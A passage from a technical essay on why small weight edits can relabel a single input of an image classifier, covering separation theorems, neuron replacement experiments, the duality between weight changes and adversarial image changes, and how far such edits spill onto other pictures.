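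The second network classified handwritten digits from MNIST and passed 200 features to the neuron. The validation set was 99 per cent of 2,500 test pictures. Adding a neuron succeeded in all 20 attempts, while replacing an existing one succeeded in 17, so the three failures probably came from losing the old neuron.

In a further test, restricting the features to between 30 and 39 dimensions reduced successes from 20 to 10 with an added neuron and from 17 to 8 with a replaced one. Doubling $\delta$ from 1/3 to 2/3 restored these figures to 20 and 17. The theorem predicts this pattern. In 35 dimensions, with exact placement, the same doubling raises the bound from far below zero to about 0.86.

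The theorem predicts the actual success rates much less well. In the main MNIST test, the authors used only the features that were non-zero for the chosen image, which left between 109 and 128 dimensions instead of 200. The feature vectors also missed the intended points by 18 to 44 per cent of $\delta R$. Even a 5 per cent miss would cut the bound for 200 dimensions from about 0.98 to 0.105, and a 10 per cent miss would make it −17. The authors acknowledge that their bound gives no information at the accuracy they reached, although every attempt with an added neuron succeeded. For the first of these attempts, the bound would have been slightly negative even with exact placement. The experiments support the geometric picture but don't confirm the probabilities calculated from it.

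### Neurons the network can do without

Replacing a neuron has no side effects on a set of pictures only if removing the old neuron would not change the network's predictions for them. Tyukin and colleagues removed each of 128 neurons in turn from the CIFAR-10 network. For 85 of them, the removal changed no predictions on the validation set. For the others, it changed fewer than 3 per cent of predictions, and in most cases fewer than 1 per cent.

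They then trained 100 MNIST networks at each of five layer widths, from 10 to 400 neurons, and again removed single neurons. Removing one of the neurons that contributed least had no effect in over 90 per cent of cases when the layer had 400 neurons, and in over 60 per cent when it had 10. In layers of 100 or 400 neurons, these removals always changed less than 0.3 per cent of predictions. When a removal did have an effect, the effect was larger in narrow layers. This fits their claim that overparameterised networks leave room for such changes, though it does not show whether width makes relabelling easier in general.

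These tests removed one neuron at a time, so they don't show that the network could lose all 85 at once. Two neurons may do the same job, in which case the network could lose either one but not both.

### Few weights, but not a small norm

Replacing one neuron changes few weights. In the MNIST network, it changes the neuron's 200 incoming weights, its threshold and its 10 outgoing weights, while the whole layer has 20,000 incoming weights. However, the Euclidean norm of the change is not necessarily small.

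If an image has a feature vector of norm 10, as in the final-layer example of the previous section, raising one class's logit by 5 through that class's own weights requires a change of norm 0.5. To have the same effect, a separate neuron with an outgoing weight of 1 must output 5 after subtracting its threshold. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value used in the experiments, the threshold is 95 per cent of the weighted sum, so the remaining 5 per cent must equal 5. The weighted sum must therefore be 100, which requires incoming weights of norm 10, twenty times the norm of the direct change.

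In general the factor is $2/(1-\gamma)$, which grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The rescaling described earlier, which shrinks the incoming weights and enlarges the outgoing weight, could reduce the total norm but could not bring it close to 0.5. Replacing an existing neuron increases the norm further, because the change must also erase the neuron's old weights. The second view thus explains how a change can be selective, but only with a larger norm.

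### A computed input, not any given photograph

The theorem starts from a random point in feature space and assumes that some input has features close to it, a condition called reachability. In the version tested, the point is a random displacement from the features of a chosen image, and the input is computed so that its features land near that point. The neuron responds to this computed input. Under the theorem, it would stay silent on the chosen image if that image belongs to the validation set.

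How closely the computed input resembles the chosen image varied between datasets. Tyukin and colleagues report that the CIFAR-10 pictures looked very similar to the originals despite having markedly different features. The MNIST digits were recognisable but visibly altered. When the authors showed 20 of the altered digits to the unmodified network, it gave 14 of them the same label as the original, so most were not ordinary adversarial examples. (The group also explains adversarial images through high-dimensional geometry, in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, but that is a different argument.)

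The theorem therefore does not guarantee that one neuron can relabel any given photograph. If a photograph's features are an average of the features of other pictures, no plane can put it alone on one side, because its weighted sum is the same average of their weighted sums and cannot exceed all of them. A photograph with a near-duplicate is also hard to single out. A plane may separate the two, but the gap is so narrow that $\gamma$ must be almost 1 and the weights very large.

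Separation is also harder in theory when points stay close to the original data. *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (2020) discusses a theorem in which the points start anywhere in a ball and each moves by a small random amount. The theorem is informative only when the dimension is rather large, and it needs more dimensions when the movements are smaller.

### The objection from sparse features

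Counting features can greatly overstate the number of dimensions available. Because of ReLU, on average only about 9 of the 128 features in the CIFAR-10 network were non-zero for a given picture. If $n$ is 9 instead of 128, the bound for that experiment is about −120 even with exact placement. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimated that describing images in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet takes far fewer variables than the images have pixels. Features computed from such images should not vary in many more independent ways than the images do.

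Tyukin and colleagues reply with a third theorem, which separates the number of dimensions in which the singled-out point may move from the number over which the other inputs are spread. The first bound combines the two. The point can then be confined to very few dimensions as long as the other inputs are spread over many. For 2,500 other inputs spread over 200 dimensions and a point that moves in only 5, the new bound is between 0.33 and 0.67, depending on accuracy. The original bound, with 5 dimensions, is useless at every accuracy they tried.

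The reply depends on a strong assumption about how the inputs' features are spread. The share of inputs whose features fall in a ball of radius $r$ must be at most $C(2r/R)^n$, where $R/2$ is the radius of a ball that contains all the features and $C$ is a constant, set to 100 in the calculation. With $n = 200$ dimensions, a ball with 80 per cent of the full radius could then hold no more than about 4 in $10^{18}$ of the inputs. If the features were spread evenly over nine dimensions, such a ball could hold 13 per cent of them. So the theorem doesn't cover data restricted to a few dimensions, although it does cover a point restricted in that way.

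Sparse features can still span many dimensions, because different pictures can activate different features. Each picture may activate only about nine of the 128 features, but there are about 19 trillion possible sets of nine. A point with an unusual combination might be easy to separate from the others. The 13 successes on CIFAR-10 show that separation is possible with sparse features, although neither theorem explains those successes.

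### Measuring separability directly

Later work by the same group replaces the number of features with a measure of how easily planes separate the data. *Relative intrinsic dimensionality is intrinsic to learning* (2023) introduced the measure, and Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, applied it to changes that alter a language model's answer to one prompt. For two feature vectors $x$ and $y$ drawn at random from the data, the intrinsic dimension at a threshold $\tau$ is

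$$-1-\log_2 P\big((x-y)\cdot y \geq \tau\big).$$

With $\tau = 0$, the event in brackets means that $x$ lies on or beyond the plane through $y$ perpendicular to $y$, so this plane does not separate $y$ from $x$. If this happens for one pair in 2,048, the intrinsic dimension is 10. For points spread evenly through a ball, the formula gives the ordinary number of dimensions.

Sutton and colleagues prove that a randomly drawn prompt activates a neuron built for another prompt with probability at most $2^{-(1+m)/2}$, where $m$ is the intrinsic dimension at a threshold slightly below zero. The limit is 1 in 32 for $m = 9$ and about 1 in a million for $m = 39$. They found intrinsic dimensions much lower than the number of features, which supports the objection to counting features. But when they tested 1,000 changes from each of two datasets, one at a time, in three language models, almost no other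 prompt in the dataset activated the neuron in the middle and later layers. The neurons were less selective in early layers, where intrinsic dimensions were lower, as the theorem predicts.

Unlike the 2021 theorem, this theorem also applies to a prompt fixed in advance, because language models have a normalisation step that places every feature vector on a sphere or a stretched version of one. No point on a sphere is an average of other points on it, so a plane can separate any one feature vector from the others. The MNIST network in the 2021 tests used batch normalisation, which rescales each feature across many pictures and does not place each picture's feature vector on a sphere. The result for language models therefore does not automatically apply to such classifiers.

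*Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence from larger image classifiers. The paper is about marking a model so that its owner can identify it. The researchers gave one neuron random weights and computed an input to which it responded strongly. They tried this with 50 random neurons in each of several layers of ResNet50 and VGG16, two standard networks trained on ImageNet. No natural picture in the validation set produced a stronger response than the computed input.

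Their theorem also changes what low-dimensional data imply. It limits the chance that a random neuron's response to a random picture exceeds a threshold $\Delta$ to roughly

$$\frac{V}{d\,(\Delta - \|\mu\|)^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $V$ their total variance and $\mu$ their mean, provided $\Delta$ is greater than $\|\mu\|$. For a fixed variance, doubling the number of features halves the limit. This is far slower than the exponential decline in the earlier theorems, but it requires no assumption that the data fill all the dimensions. Sutton and colleagues conclude that the best case is a large feature space in which the data vary along only a few main directions, because a random direction then has little in common with them. Data of this kind make it easier to single out a computed input whose features leave those few directions. An ordinary photograph, whose features vary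 along the same directions as everyone else's, gains nothing from the extra dimensions.

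## Third view: weight changes and adversarial images exploit the same sensitivity

On the third view, adversarial examples and relabelling by weight changes exploit the same weakness. A layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, so changing the picture and changing the weights can have exactly the same effect on the rest of the network. If the first layer is fully connected, each adversarial example corresponds to a weight change that relabels the original picture. However, a weight change that relabels the picture often has no corresponding adversarial example, and the correspondence may not hold in either direction for convolutional networks, which many image classifiers use.

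### An image change as a weight change

Let $W$ be the weight matrix of a dense first layer, $x$ a picture and $\delta$ a small change to the picture. For the altered picture the layer computes $W(x+\delta) = Wx + W\delta$. A weight change $\Delta$ has the same effect on the unaltered picture if $\Delta x = W\delta$. Since $x^\top x = \|x\|^2$, one solution is

$$\Delta = \frac{W\delta\, x^\top}{\|x\|^2}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad (W+\Delta)\,x = W(x+\delta).$$

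The later layers receive the same values whether we change the image or edit the weights, so the logits are identical. If $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example, the edited network therefore gives $x$ the same wrong label that the original network gives $x+\delta$. The weight edit has rank one. This equality is exact for changes of any size and needs no assumption about the rest of the network.

Feng, Zhang and Tu (2022) derived this relation for any dense layer in *Activity-weight duality in feed forward neural networks reveals two co-determinants for generalization*, using the layer's feature vector in place of the picture. The relation gives Evans and Tanner's smallest edit for a single picture, with $D = W\delta$. To explain why some networks do better on new data, Feng and colleagues paired test pictures with the nearest training picture of the same class and replaced the difference between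 the two with a weight change. They could then study errors on new pictures through the loss on training pictures.

The equivalent weight change has norm $\|W\delta\|/\|x\|$. The spectral norm $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can lengthen a vector, so

$$\|\Delta\| \leq \frac{\|W\|\,\|\delta\|}{\|x\|}.$$

The weight change $\Delta$, as a fraction of the spectral norm $\|W\|$, is never larger than the image change as a fraction of the picture's norm. For example, if the picture has norm 25, the image change has norm 0.5 and $\|W\|$ is 4, then $\Delta$ has norm at most $4 \times 0.5/25 = 0.08$. This is 2 per cent of $\|W\|$, and the image change is also 2 per cent of the picture's norm. Multiplying the whole layer by ten doesn't affect this comparison, because $\Delta$ and $\|W\|$ both grow tenfold.

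Relabelling an input may need a much smaller weight change than the one equivalent to a feature change. In the last layer of the toy network, the smallest feature change that makes the "cat" and "dog" logits equal for the picture at (3, 4) is (−1.5, 0.5). It also lowers the "fox" logit from 1 to −1.5, which isn't necessary to make the other two equal. The equivalent weight change reproduces this drop, so its norm is 0.58, about twice the 0.28 needed to make the "cat" and "dog" logits equal.

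For any other picture $x'$, the edit acts like adding $c\,\delta$ to that picture, where $c = x\cdot x'/\|x\|^2$. The edit doesn't affect a picture perpendicular to $x$, but raw pixel values are never negative, so $c$ is usually well above zero for photographs. In the toy network, the cat at (2, 3) receives 72 per cent of the feature change and is relabelled "dog", while the cat at (4, 2) receives 80 per cent and keeps its label. The identity therefore explains how a small edit can relabel a picture, but not why other pictures would keep their labels.

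### Where the identity fails

A convolutional layer slides small filters across the picture and applies the same weights at every position. As *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* notes, a few shared weights determine every entry in the layer's matrix, so it is not a general matrix. To reproduce an image change exactly, a filter change would need the right effect at every position. A filter three pixels square has 27 weights for a colour picture and can produce 1,024 outputs on a CIFAR-10 picture, one for each position, so 27 unknowns would have to satisfy 1,024 equations.

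Changes to a convolutional layer's filters usually can't imitate an adversarial change to the image. Suppose a photograph contains two identical patches of clear sky, and an adversary alters only one of them. Any filter gives the same output for both original patches, even after its weights change, so changing the filters can't imitate an alteration that makes the outputs differ.

However, a filter change could lower the margin by as much as an image change does without having the same effect at each position. So although shared filters remove the guarantee that an equivalent weight change exists, they don't necessarily make relabelling harder.

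The derivation by Feng and colleagues also assumes that no skip connection carries information past the edited layer. Residual networks such as ResNet have many skip connections. If a change to a layer's input also reaches later layers through one of them, editing that layer's weights reproduces only part of the change's effect.

The reverse translation, from a weight change to an image change, can fail even in a dense layer. An image change $\delta$ matches a weight change $\Delta$ only if $W\delta = \Delta x$, so $\Delta x$ must lie in the range of $W$, the set of outputs the layer can produce. If the layer has more neurons than inputs, most vectors lie outside that range.

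The toy network's last layer has three neurons and takes two features as input. The first edit to this layer raised the "dog" logit by 2.5 and left the "cat" and "fox" logits unchanged. No change to the features can have the same effect. To keep the "cat" logit fixed, the second feature would have to fall by twice as much as the first rises, but the "fox" logit would then rise by three times the increase in the first feature. Both logits therefore stay fixed only if neither feature changes, which leaves the "dog" logit unchanged too.

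Even when an image change has the same effect as a small weight change, it may be far too large to count as an adversarial example. For an image of norm 25, a weight change of norm 0.08 can move the layer's output by 2. If $W$ multiplies lengths by 4 in the relevant direction, an image change of norm 0.5 has the same effect. If $W$ multiplies lengths by only 0.04 in that direction, the image change would need a norm of 50, twice that of the image itself.

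### The gradient inequality

A similar relation holds between gradients. Let $f$ be the margin, and let $g$ be its gradient with respect to the first layer's output $Wx$. By the chain rule, the gradients with respect to the weights and the picture are

$$\nabla_W f = g\,x^\top, \qquad \nabla_x f = W^\top g.$$

The first has norm $\|g\|\,\|x\|$, and the second has norm at most $\|W\|\,\|g\|$. Eliminating $\|g\|$ gives

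$$\|\nabla_x f\| \leq \frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_W f\|.$$

In the example above, the factor $\|W\|/\|x\|$ is 0.16, so if the weight gradient has norm 10, the input gradient has norm at most 1.6. With a margin of 5, the smallest first-layer change that relabels the picture has an estimated norm of 0.5 to first order, which is 12.5 per cent of the layer's spectral norm. The same estimate for a change to the picture is at least 3.1, or 12.5 per cent of the picture's norm. To first order, low sensitivity to the first layer's weights therefore limits sensitivity to the picture.

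However, a network can be sensitive to changes in its weights without being sensitive to changes in the picture. Suppose two neurons have identical incoming weights, and one adds to a logit exactly what the other subtracts. Their contributions cancel for every picture, so changing the picture has no effect on the logit through these neurons. If the incoming weights of only one neuron change, the contributions no longer cancel. In the formula, $W^\top g$ is zero even though $g$ is not. Training a network to resist altered pictures could therefore leave it just as sensitive to weight changes. A later section checks this possibility against experiments.

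The inequality can also fail when a filter is shared across pixels. For example, a network might apply a filter with a single nonzero weight $w$ to each pixel of a two-pixel image, then use a second layer to subtract one filter output from the other, giving $w(x_1-x_2)$. If the pixels are equal, changing $w$ has no effect but changing one pixel does, so the filter's gradient is zero while the input gradient is nonzero.

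*On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021) uses the gradient inequality to explain why networks do better on new data when training ends in a flat region. It assumes a squared-error loss and a network that fits every training example exactly. The sum of the loss's curvatures then equals the average squared weight gradient of the network's output, so weight gradients are small in a flat region. By the inequality, input gradients are small there too.

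Ma and Ying include convolutional networks among those with the required structure. But their formula assumes every entry of the first layer's matrix can change independently, and the two-pixel example shows how it can fail when entries share a weight. Their experiments still suggest a link in practice. They trained a dense network on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and a convolutional network, VGG-11, on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate and batch size for each. The average sizes of the weight and input gradients were strongly correlated across the results for each network.

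The inequality alone would allow many networks to have large weight gradients and small input gradients, so this correlation is evidence of a closer link between the two gradients than the inequality proves. The correlation doesn't show that reducing one gradient would always reduce the other, because the learning rate and batch size may have affected both.

Ma and Ying's result also concerns averages, which reveal little about any one picture. If the squared norm of the input gradient averages 1 over 50,000 training pictures, a single picture could still have a gradient of norm 224. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* similarly warns that a large rise in loss on an adversarial example can disappear when losses are averaged.

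*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that a robustness guarantee failed for a related reason. The guarantee used flatness to calculate how far an input could safely move, and left out the first-order change in the loss because the gradient of the average loss is zero at a minimum. But individual examples can have nonzero gradients that cancel in the average. Opazo's counterexample has three training examples with the same input, two in one class and one in the other. Moving the input by 1 per cent raised the loss for one example over 210 times as much as the guarantee allowed.

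Opazo also tested five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, changing each picture's final feature vector by 0.1 per cent of its length. The first-order term left out of the guarantee was typically 10.6 times as large as the curvature term included in it. This doesn't contradict the gradient inequality, which bounds first-order sensitivity. But a network that is flat on average can still be sensitive for the picture someone wants to relabel.

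### Which explanations of adversarial images apply to weights

The first view already applied the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues to weights, and a single neuron shows how closely the two versions match. Suppose it receives the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 picture, and its weights have an average size of 0.05. Moving every pixel value by 0.01, up or down according to the sign of its weight, raises the sum by

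$$3072 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 \approx 1.5.$$

If the average pixel value is 0.5, raising every weight by 0.001 has the same effect, which is the simplest case of the identity. Each change is 2 per cent of the average size of the values it alters.

Other explanations depend on where adversarial images lie. One is that they fall in regions where real pictures almost never occur, so training has done little to determine the labels there. This explanation needs modification to cover relabelling by a weight change, which leaves the photograph itself unaltered. The identity suggests a modification, since a weight change can give an ordinary photograph the features that an unusual altered picture would have had. But the new features need not be unusual. If $\delta$ is the difference between a cat picture and a dog picture, the equivalent weight edit makes the network treat the cat exactly as it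 treated the dog, though that edit would normally be much larger.

#### Random noise and chosen changes

*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* tries to explain why networks withstand large random noise but not small chosen changes. In the comparison mentioned under the first view, the researchers split CIFAR-10 into pairs of classes and trained a network for each pair. Their attack succeeded on about 90 per cent of test pictures. They then gave each vulnerable picture 2,000 random changes, up to ten times as long as the shortest successful attack found for it. The networks misclassified only about 41 per cent of these pictures even once. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 94 per cent of pictures, but random changes up to ten times as long caused errors on only 2.5 per cent of the vulnerable pictures.

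Their basic argument supposes that the boundary between two classes is flat near a picture and lies at a distance $a$. If a random change comes from a ball of radius $b$ in $n$ dimensions, the probability of crossing the boundary is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{a^2}{b^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 picture and a radius ten times the distance, this is about one in ten million. With 2,000 attempts, the chance of at least one error would be at most about 0.02 per cent, far below the measured 41 per cent. The gap may arise because real boundaries curve near many pictures, or the attack may have missed the shortest change. The flat model correctly predicts that chosen changes are far more effective than random ones, but it greatly exaggerates how well these networks resist noise.

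In a fuller model, the points of each class are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, and the centres of the two balls are only 0.1 apart. The classifier divides the space with a plane halfway between the centres. In two dimensions it would often be wrong, because the balls overlap almost completely. But almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies very close to any given plane through its centre, so in 10,000 dimensions the classifier mislabels at most about two points in a million. For the same reason, almost every point is within 0.1 of the boundary. A random change drawn from a ball of radius 0.5 causes an error less than 0.4 per cent of the time.

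The flat-boundary formula applies unchanged to weights, because it concerns only a point and a plane. In the final layer, the boundary between two classes is exactly flat. In the earlier example with 5,120 final-layer weights, a chosen change of norm 0.35 made the runner-up's logit equal to the correct class's. A random change from a ball of radius 3.5 would do this with a probability of at most about 3 in a trillion. Chosen directions also matter in robust networks. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) reports that loss on adversarial images rises quickly along adversarial weight directions, even for very small steps.

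The model's argument that most points lie close to the boundary doesn't apply to weights, because it depends on many pictures being spread through a ball, and a trained network has only one set of weights, which wasn't picked at random. The geometry explains why a random weight change rarely relabels a picture, but it can't show that a small, deliberately chosen change will succeed. Even for images, the model assumes that the distance between the classes is small.

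The model also predicts that adversarial changes are often universal. A change that pushes one point well past the boundary will probably relabel other points of the same class, and this becomes more likely as the dimension rises. If real pictures behave the same way, a weight change copied from an adversarial example will tend to relabel other pictures too, because it acts like adding part of the same perturbation to them. Relabelling only selected pictures would then need a different edit.

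#### Convolutional networks with random weights

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) analyzes the network itself, whereas the high-dimensional model describes only the data and a boundary. The paper's main theorem concerns untrained convolutional networks with random weights that choose between two classes by the sign of a single output. For a given input, one gradient step flips the sign with a probability of at least 0.95. If most input values are not close to zero, the step's length is at most a constant times $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values.

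For a 224 × 224 colour image, $1/\sqrt{d}$ is about 0.26 per cent. The actual change could be considerably larger, because the constant depends on the network's depth and activation function. Apart from the constant, the change is essentially the smallest possible, because even a random linear classifier requires one of this order.

The proof sketch uses three facts that hold with high probability: the output has size at most $a$, its input gradient has norm at least $C$, and the gradient changes by no more than $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$. The gradient's norm therefore stays at least $2C/3$ over that distance, so following the gradient for $2a/C$ moves the output by at least $4a/3$, which is enough to change its sign. This is the first-order estimate from the first view, with an added guarantee that the gradient stays large enough for the label to change.

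The theorem does not apply directly to weights because filters are shared. For dense networks with random weights, the paper cites earlier theorems that give image changes of about the same relative size. The identity turns such an image change into a first-layer change whose size relative to the layer's spectral norm is no larger than the relative size of the image change. Under those theorems' conditions, the relative first-layer change needed to relabel an input therefore shrinks as the number of pixels grows.

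Trained classifiers may behave differently, because training can produce margins that a random network lacks. The convolutional theorem also requires a fixed depth, limits how much the layers can widen, and excludes ReLU, although it covers smooth versions of it. Still, the theorem shows that small adversarial changes can exist before a network has learned anything. Explanations based on learned patterns, such as the non-robust features account discussed later, therefore can't account for all adversarial examples.

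### Choosing the wrong label

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (June 2026) measured how much larger an image change must be to produce a particular wrong label rather than any wrong label. They built three datasets and reduced each picture to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels square. One dataset contains vegetable seeds in 15 classes, another contains food in 30, and the third contains AI-generated images, each of which the network must match to one of ten generators.

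For each dataset they trained 64 networks, covering four architectures, four resolutions and four training or defence methods. Their attack followed the gradient in small steps and stopped when the label changed. They recorded the mean squared error (the average squared change per pixel value) needed for the attack to succeed on 90 per cent of pictures. They also compared targeted and untargeted attacks on the most robust network at each resolution.

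The table shows the targeted error divided by the untargeted error, averaged over target classes. The figure for the hardest target class is in brackets.

| Dataset | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 3.82 (6.25) | 3.32 (4.50) | 2.17 (2.97) | 2.25 (3.15) |
| Food | 3.56 (5.46) | 3.17 (5.00) | 2.92 (4.15) | 2.63 (4.41) |
| Image generators | 3.46 (6.46) | 2.27 (3.41) | 2.52 (3.71) | 3.90 (6.48) |

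These figures compare squared changes, so a ratio of 3.9 means the targeted change is about twice as long. Choosing the label made the change 1.5 to 2 times as long on average, and 1.7 to 2.5 times as long for the hardest target class.

The average ratio falls steadily for food and mostly falls for vegetable seeds. For image generators it falls at first but ends higher than it began. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the changes at high resolution were so small that minor numerical errors distorted the ratio. The most robust network for the image-generator dataset also changed with resolution, from MobileNet to EfficientNet and then to a network based on CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text. Differences between these networks may explain some of the rise.

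The absolute gap between targeted and untargeted error shrank at every step in all three datasets. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both errors also shrank. If both had fallen tenfold, the gap would have shrunk tenfold with no change in the relative difficulty of choosing a label.

For vegetable seeds, higher-resolution pictures needed smaller changes per pixel but a larger total change. Between the lowest and highest resolutions, the untargeted error fell by a factor of about 15, but the number of pixel values rose by a factor of 39, so the Euclidean norm of the change rose from about 2.9 to 4.6. The change per pixel is the better guide for the identity, which compares the size of an image change with the size of the picture.

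The paper also extends an earlier theorem about untargeted attacks to targeted ones. It assumes that every class occupies at least a fixed share $V$ of the space of possible pictures and that real pictures are spread smoothly over that space. If $m$ is the untargeted error and $n$ the number of pixel values, the ratio of targeted to untargeted error is at most

$$\left(1+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V)}{\pi n m}}\right)^2.$$

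The ratio approaches 1 as $n$ grows with $m$ fixed. For the vegetable seeds, with an equal share for each of the 15 classes, the formula gives limits of 2.7 at the lowest resolution and 2.0 at the highest. The measured ratios were higher, at 3.8 and 2.25.

Real pictures don't meet the theorem's conditions, so this doesn't contradict it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated that the fraction of the space each class fills shrinks exponentially as resolution rises. With such concentrated data, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of success falls below zero and gives no information. They leave open whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of real pictures or the structure of the networks.

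A comparable experiment would measure the smallest weight change that gives each picture its runner-up label, and the smallest that gives it each other label, in networks of different sizes. Evans and Tanner targeted only the runner-up in their five-layer test, and Sun and colleagues measured accuracy over whole datasets. Neither experiment shows how much more the weights must change to produce a chosen label than to produce the runner-up.

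In the final layer, the gaps between logits partly explain how large a change is needed. In the toy network, making the "dog" logit equal to the "cat" logit takes a weight change of norm 0.28, and bringing "fox" level with the other two takes 0.57. The second change is about twice as large because the "fox" logit is 4 below the "cat" logit, while the "dog" logit is only 2 below. If the features change instead of the weights, the corresponding distances are 1.58 and 2.94, a ratio of about 1.9.

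The norm of the feature vector scales the edits for all target classes by the same factor, so it doesn't change their relative sizes. Widening the layer therefore reduces the relative size of the edit for a chosen label only if it also brings the wrong classes' logits closer together, compared with their distance from the correct class's logit.

When the first layer is dense, the identity can be used to calculate an upper limit on the weight change needed for a chosen label from a targeted image attack. If changing a picture by 2 per cent of its norm produces that label, then changing the layer's weights by at most 2 per cent of their spectral norm produces it for the original picture. The networks in the June 2026 study start with convolutional filters, so its image measurements do not give such limits for their weights.

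## Whether one input can be relabelled without relabelling others

The classifier applies the same weights to every image, so a weight change that relabels one image also shifts the logits of others. The size of the shift depends mainly on how much the images' features overlap, and for changes to the final layer, a short calculation gives it.

### How far other pictures move

The smallest final-layer edit subtracts a multiple of the target picture's feature vector $z$ from the correct class's row of weights and adds the same multiple to the runner-up's. For another picture with feature vector $z'$, the gap between the logits of those two classes falls by

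$$\gamma\,\frac{z\cdot z'}{\|z\|^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the target's margin. If the two feature vectors have the same norm, the fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. In the earlier example the edit lowers the target's margin by 5. It lowers the same gap by 0.5 for a picture at cosine 0.1, and by 4.5 for a picture at cosine 0.9.

Whether the other picture changes label depends on its own margin. At cosine 0.9, a picture with the same correct class and runner-up as the target changes label if its margin was below 4.5. A picture of the runner-up class becomes less likely to change label, because its own class's logit rises relative to that of the target's class. For a picture of a third class, the runner-up's logit rises by 2.25 while its own class's logit does not change. The pictures most at risk are therefore those from the target's class with similar features and small margins.

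ReLU makes it harder to relabel one picture alone by editing the final layer. The features it passes on are never negative, so the cosine between two feature vectors is never negative either. The edit therefore shifts every picture's scores in the same direction or leaves them unchanged.

### Overlap of gradients

For edits to other layers, the gradient of the logit gap takes the place of the feature vector. Let $g$ be the gradient for the target and $g'$ the gradient of the same gap for another picture. The smallest edit, to first order, is $-\gamma g/\|g\|^2$, and it changes the other picture's gap by

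$$-\gamma\,\frac{g\cdot g'}{\|g\|^2}.$$

Theorists call the inner product $g \cdot g'$ the neural tangent kernel, a term they first defined for extremely wide networks with random weights.

In a fully connected layer, the gradient is the outer product of the layer's input $z$ and the sensitivity $s$ of the gap to the layer's output, so the inner product of two pictures' gradients is $g\cdot g' = (s\cdot s')(z\cdot z')$. In the final layer, $s$ is the same for every picture and only the features $z$ matter. In a hidden layer, two pictures may activate different neurons in later layers, and their sensitivities then differ. Suppose the features have a cosine of 0.9 and the sensitivities 0.5, with equal norms. An edit that moves the target by 5 then moves the other picture by 2.25, compared with 4.5 if the sensitivities were the same. A hidden-layer edit can therefore be more selective, if the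 features at that layer do not overlap much more than they do in the final layer.

He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, worked this out for a two-layer ReLU network with random weights. One training step on a picture $x$ changes the output for another picture $x'$, relative to the change for $x$ itself, by approximately

$$\frac{x\cdot x'+1}{\|x\|^2+1}\times\text{(share of the neurons active for } x \text{ that are also active for } x').$$

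A network without activation functions has only the first factor. In a ReLU network with random weights, two inputs at an angle $\theta$ share a fraction of about $1-\theta/\pi$ of their active neurons, which is 86 per cent at cosine 0.9 and 53 per cent at cosine 0.1. Moving the target by 5 would then move the input at cosine 0.9 by about 3.9 and the input at cosine 0.1 by 0.27. ReLU roughly halves the effect on unrelated inputs but reduces it only slightly for inputs very similar to the target.

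### Local elasticity

He and Su call a classifier locally elastic if a training step on one input changes the predictions for similar inputs a lot and for dissimilar inputs only a little. *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets* (2021) describes this in terms of classes, with an update on a cat changing the predictions for other cats much more than those for dogs.

The clearest evidence comes from artificial data. He and Su trained networks to separate two intertwined closed curves and measured how the effect of an update fell with distance along the curve. The correlation between distance and relative effect was −0.97 in the ReLU network and −0.48 in a linear network of the same size, which had no activation functions. On a second artificial shape, the correlations were −0.92 and −0.14. Even so, the average update in the ReLU network moved another point's output 44 per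 cent as far as it moved the target point's output, compared with 68 per cent in the linear network.

The evidence for photographs is thinner. One update of a pretrained ResNet-152 on a tabby cat shifted its predictions for a tiger cat by 0.03 and for a warplane by 0.002, measured by a standard distance between probability distributions. The warplane was closer to the tabby in raw pixels, so the network's own features determined the effect. He and Su repeated the test with 50 tabby cats and report a significant difference in the same direction. But the average relative effects they list are 4.4 for tiger cats and 6.6 for warplanes, which by their own definition would mean that the predictions for warplanes moved more.

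They also used the effects of updates to measure how similar pictures are, and an algorithm used this measure to sort unlabelled pictures into two classes. With a convolutional network, this sorted pairs of handwritten digits with 64 to 98 per cent accuracy. A small three-layer residual network showed little of the effect. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the ReLU networks were 50 to 63 per cent accurate, where guessing gives 50. The evidence for local elasticity is therefore strong for simple data but only suggestive for natural images.

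Where it holds, it limits how many pictures an edit affects and determines which ones. An edit that relabels one picture of a cat as "dog" tends to push other cat pictures towards "dog" and has little effect on pictures of lorries.

### The price of holding other pictures fixed

An editor can try to remove side effects by requiring that certain other pictures keep exactly the same logits. In the final layer, each row of the weight change must then be perpendicular to the feature vectors of all those pictures. Split the target's feature vector into a part that lies in their span, meaning that some weighted sum of their feature vectors reproduces it, and a remainder $z_\perp$ perpendicular to the span. Only the remainder can still move the target's logits. The smallest edit that closes the margin adds $\gamma z_\perp/(2\|z_\perp\|^2)$ to the runner-up's row and subtracts it from the correct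 class's row, and its norm is

$$\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{2}\,\|z_\perp\|}.$$

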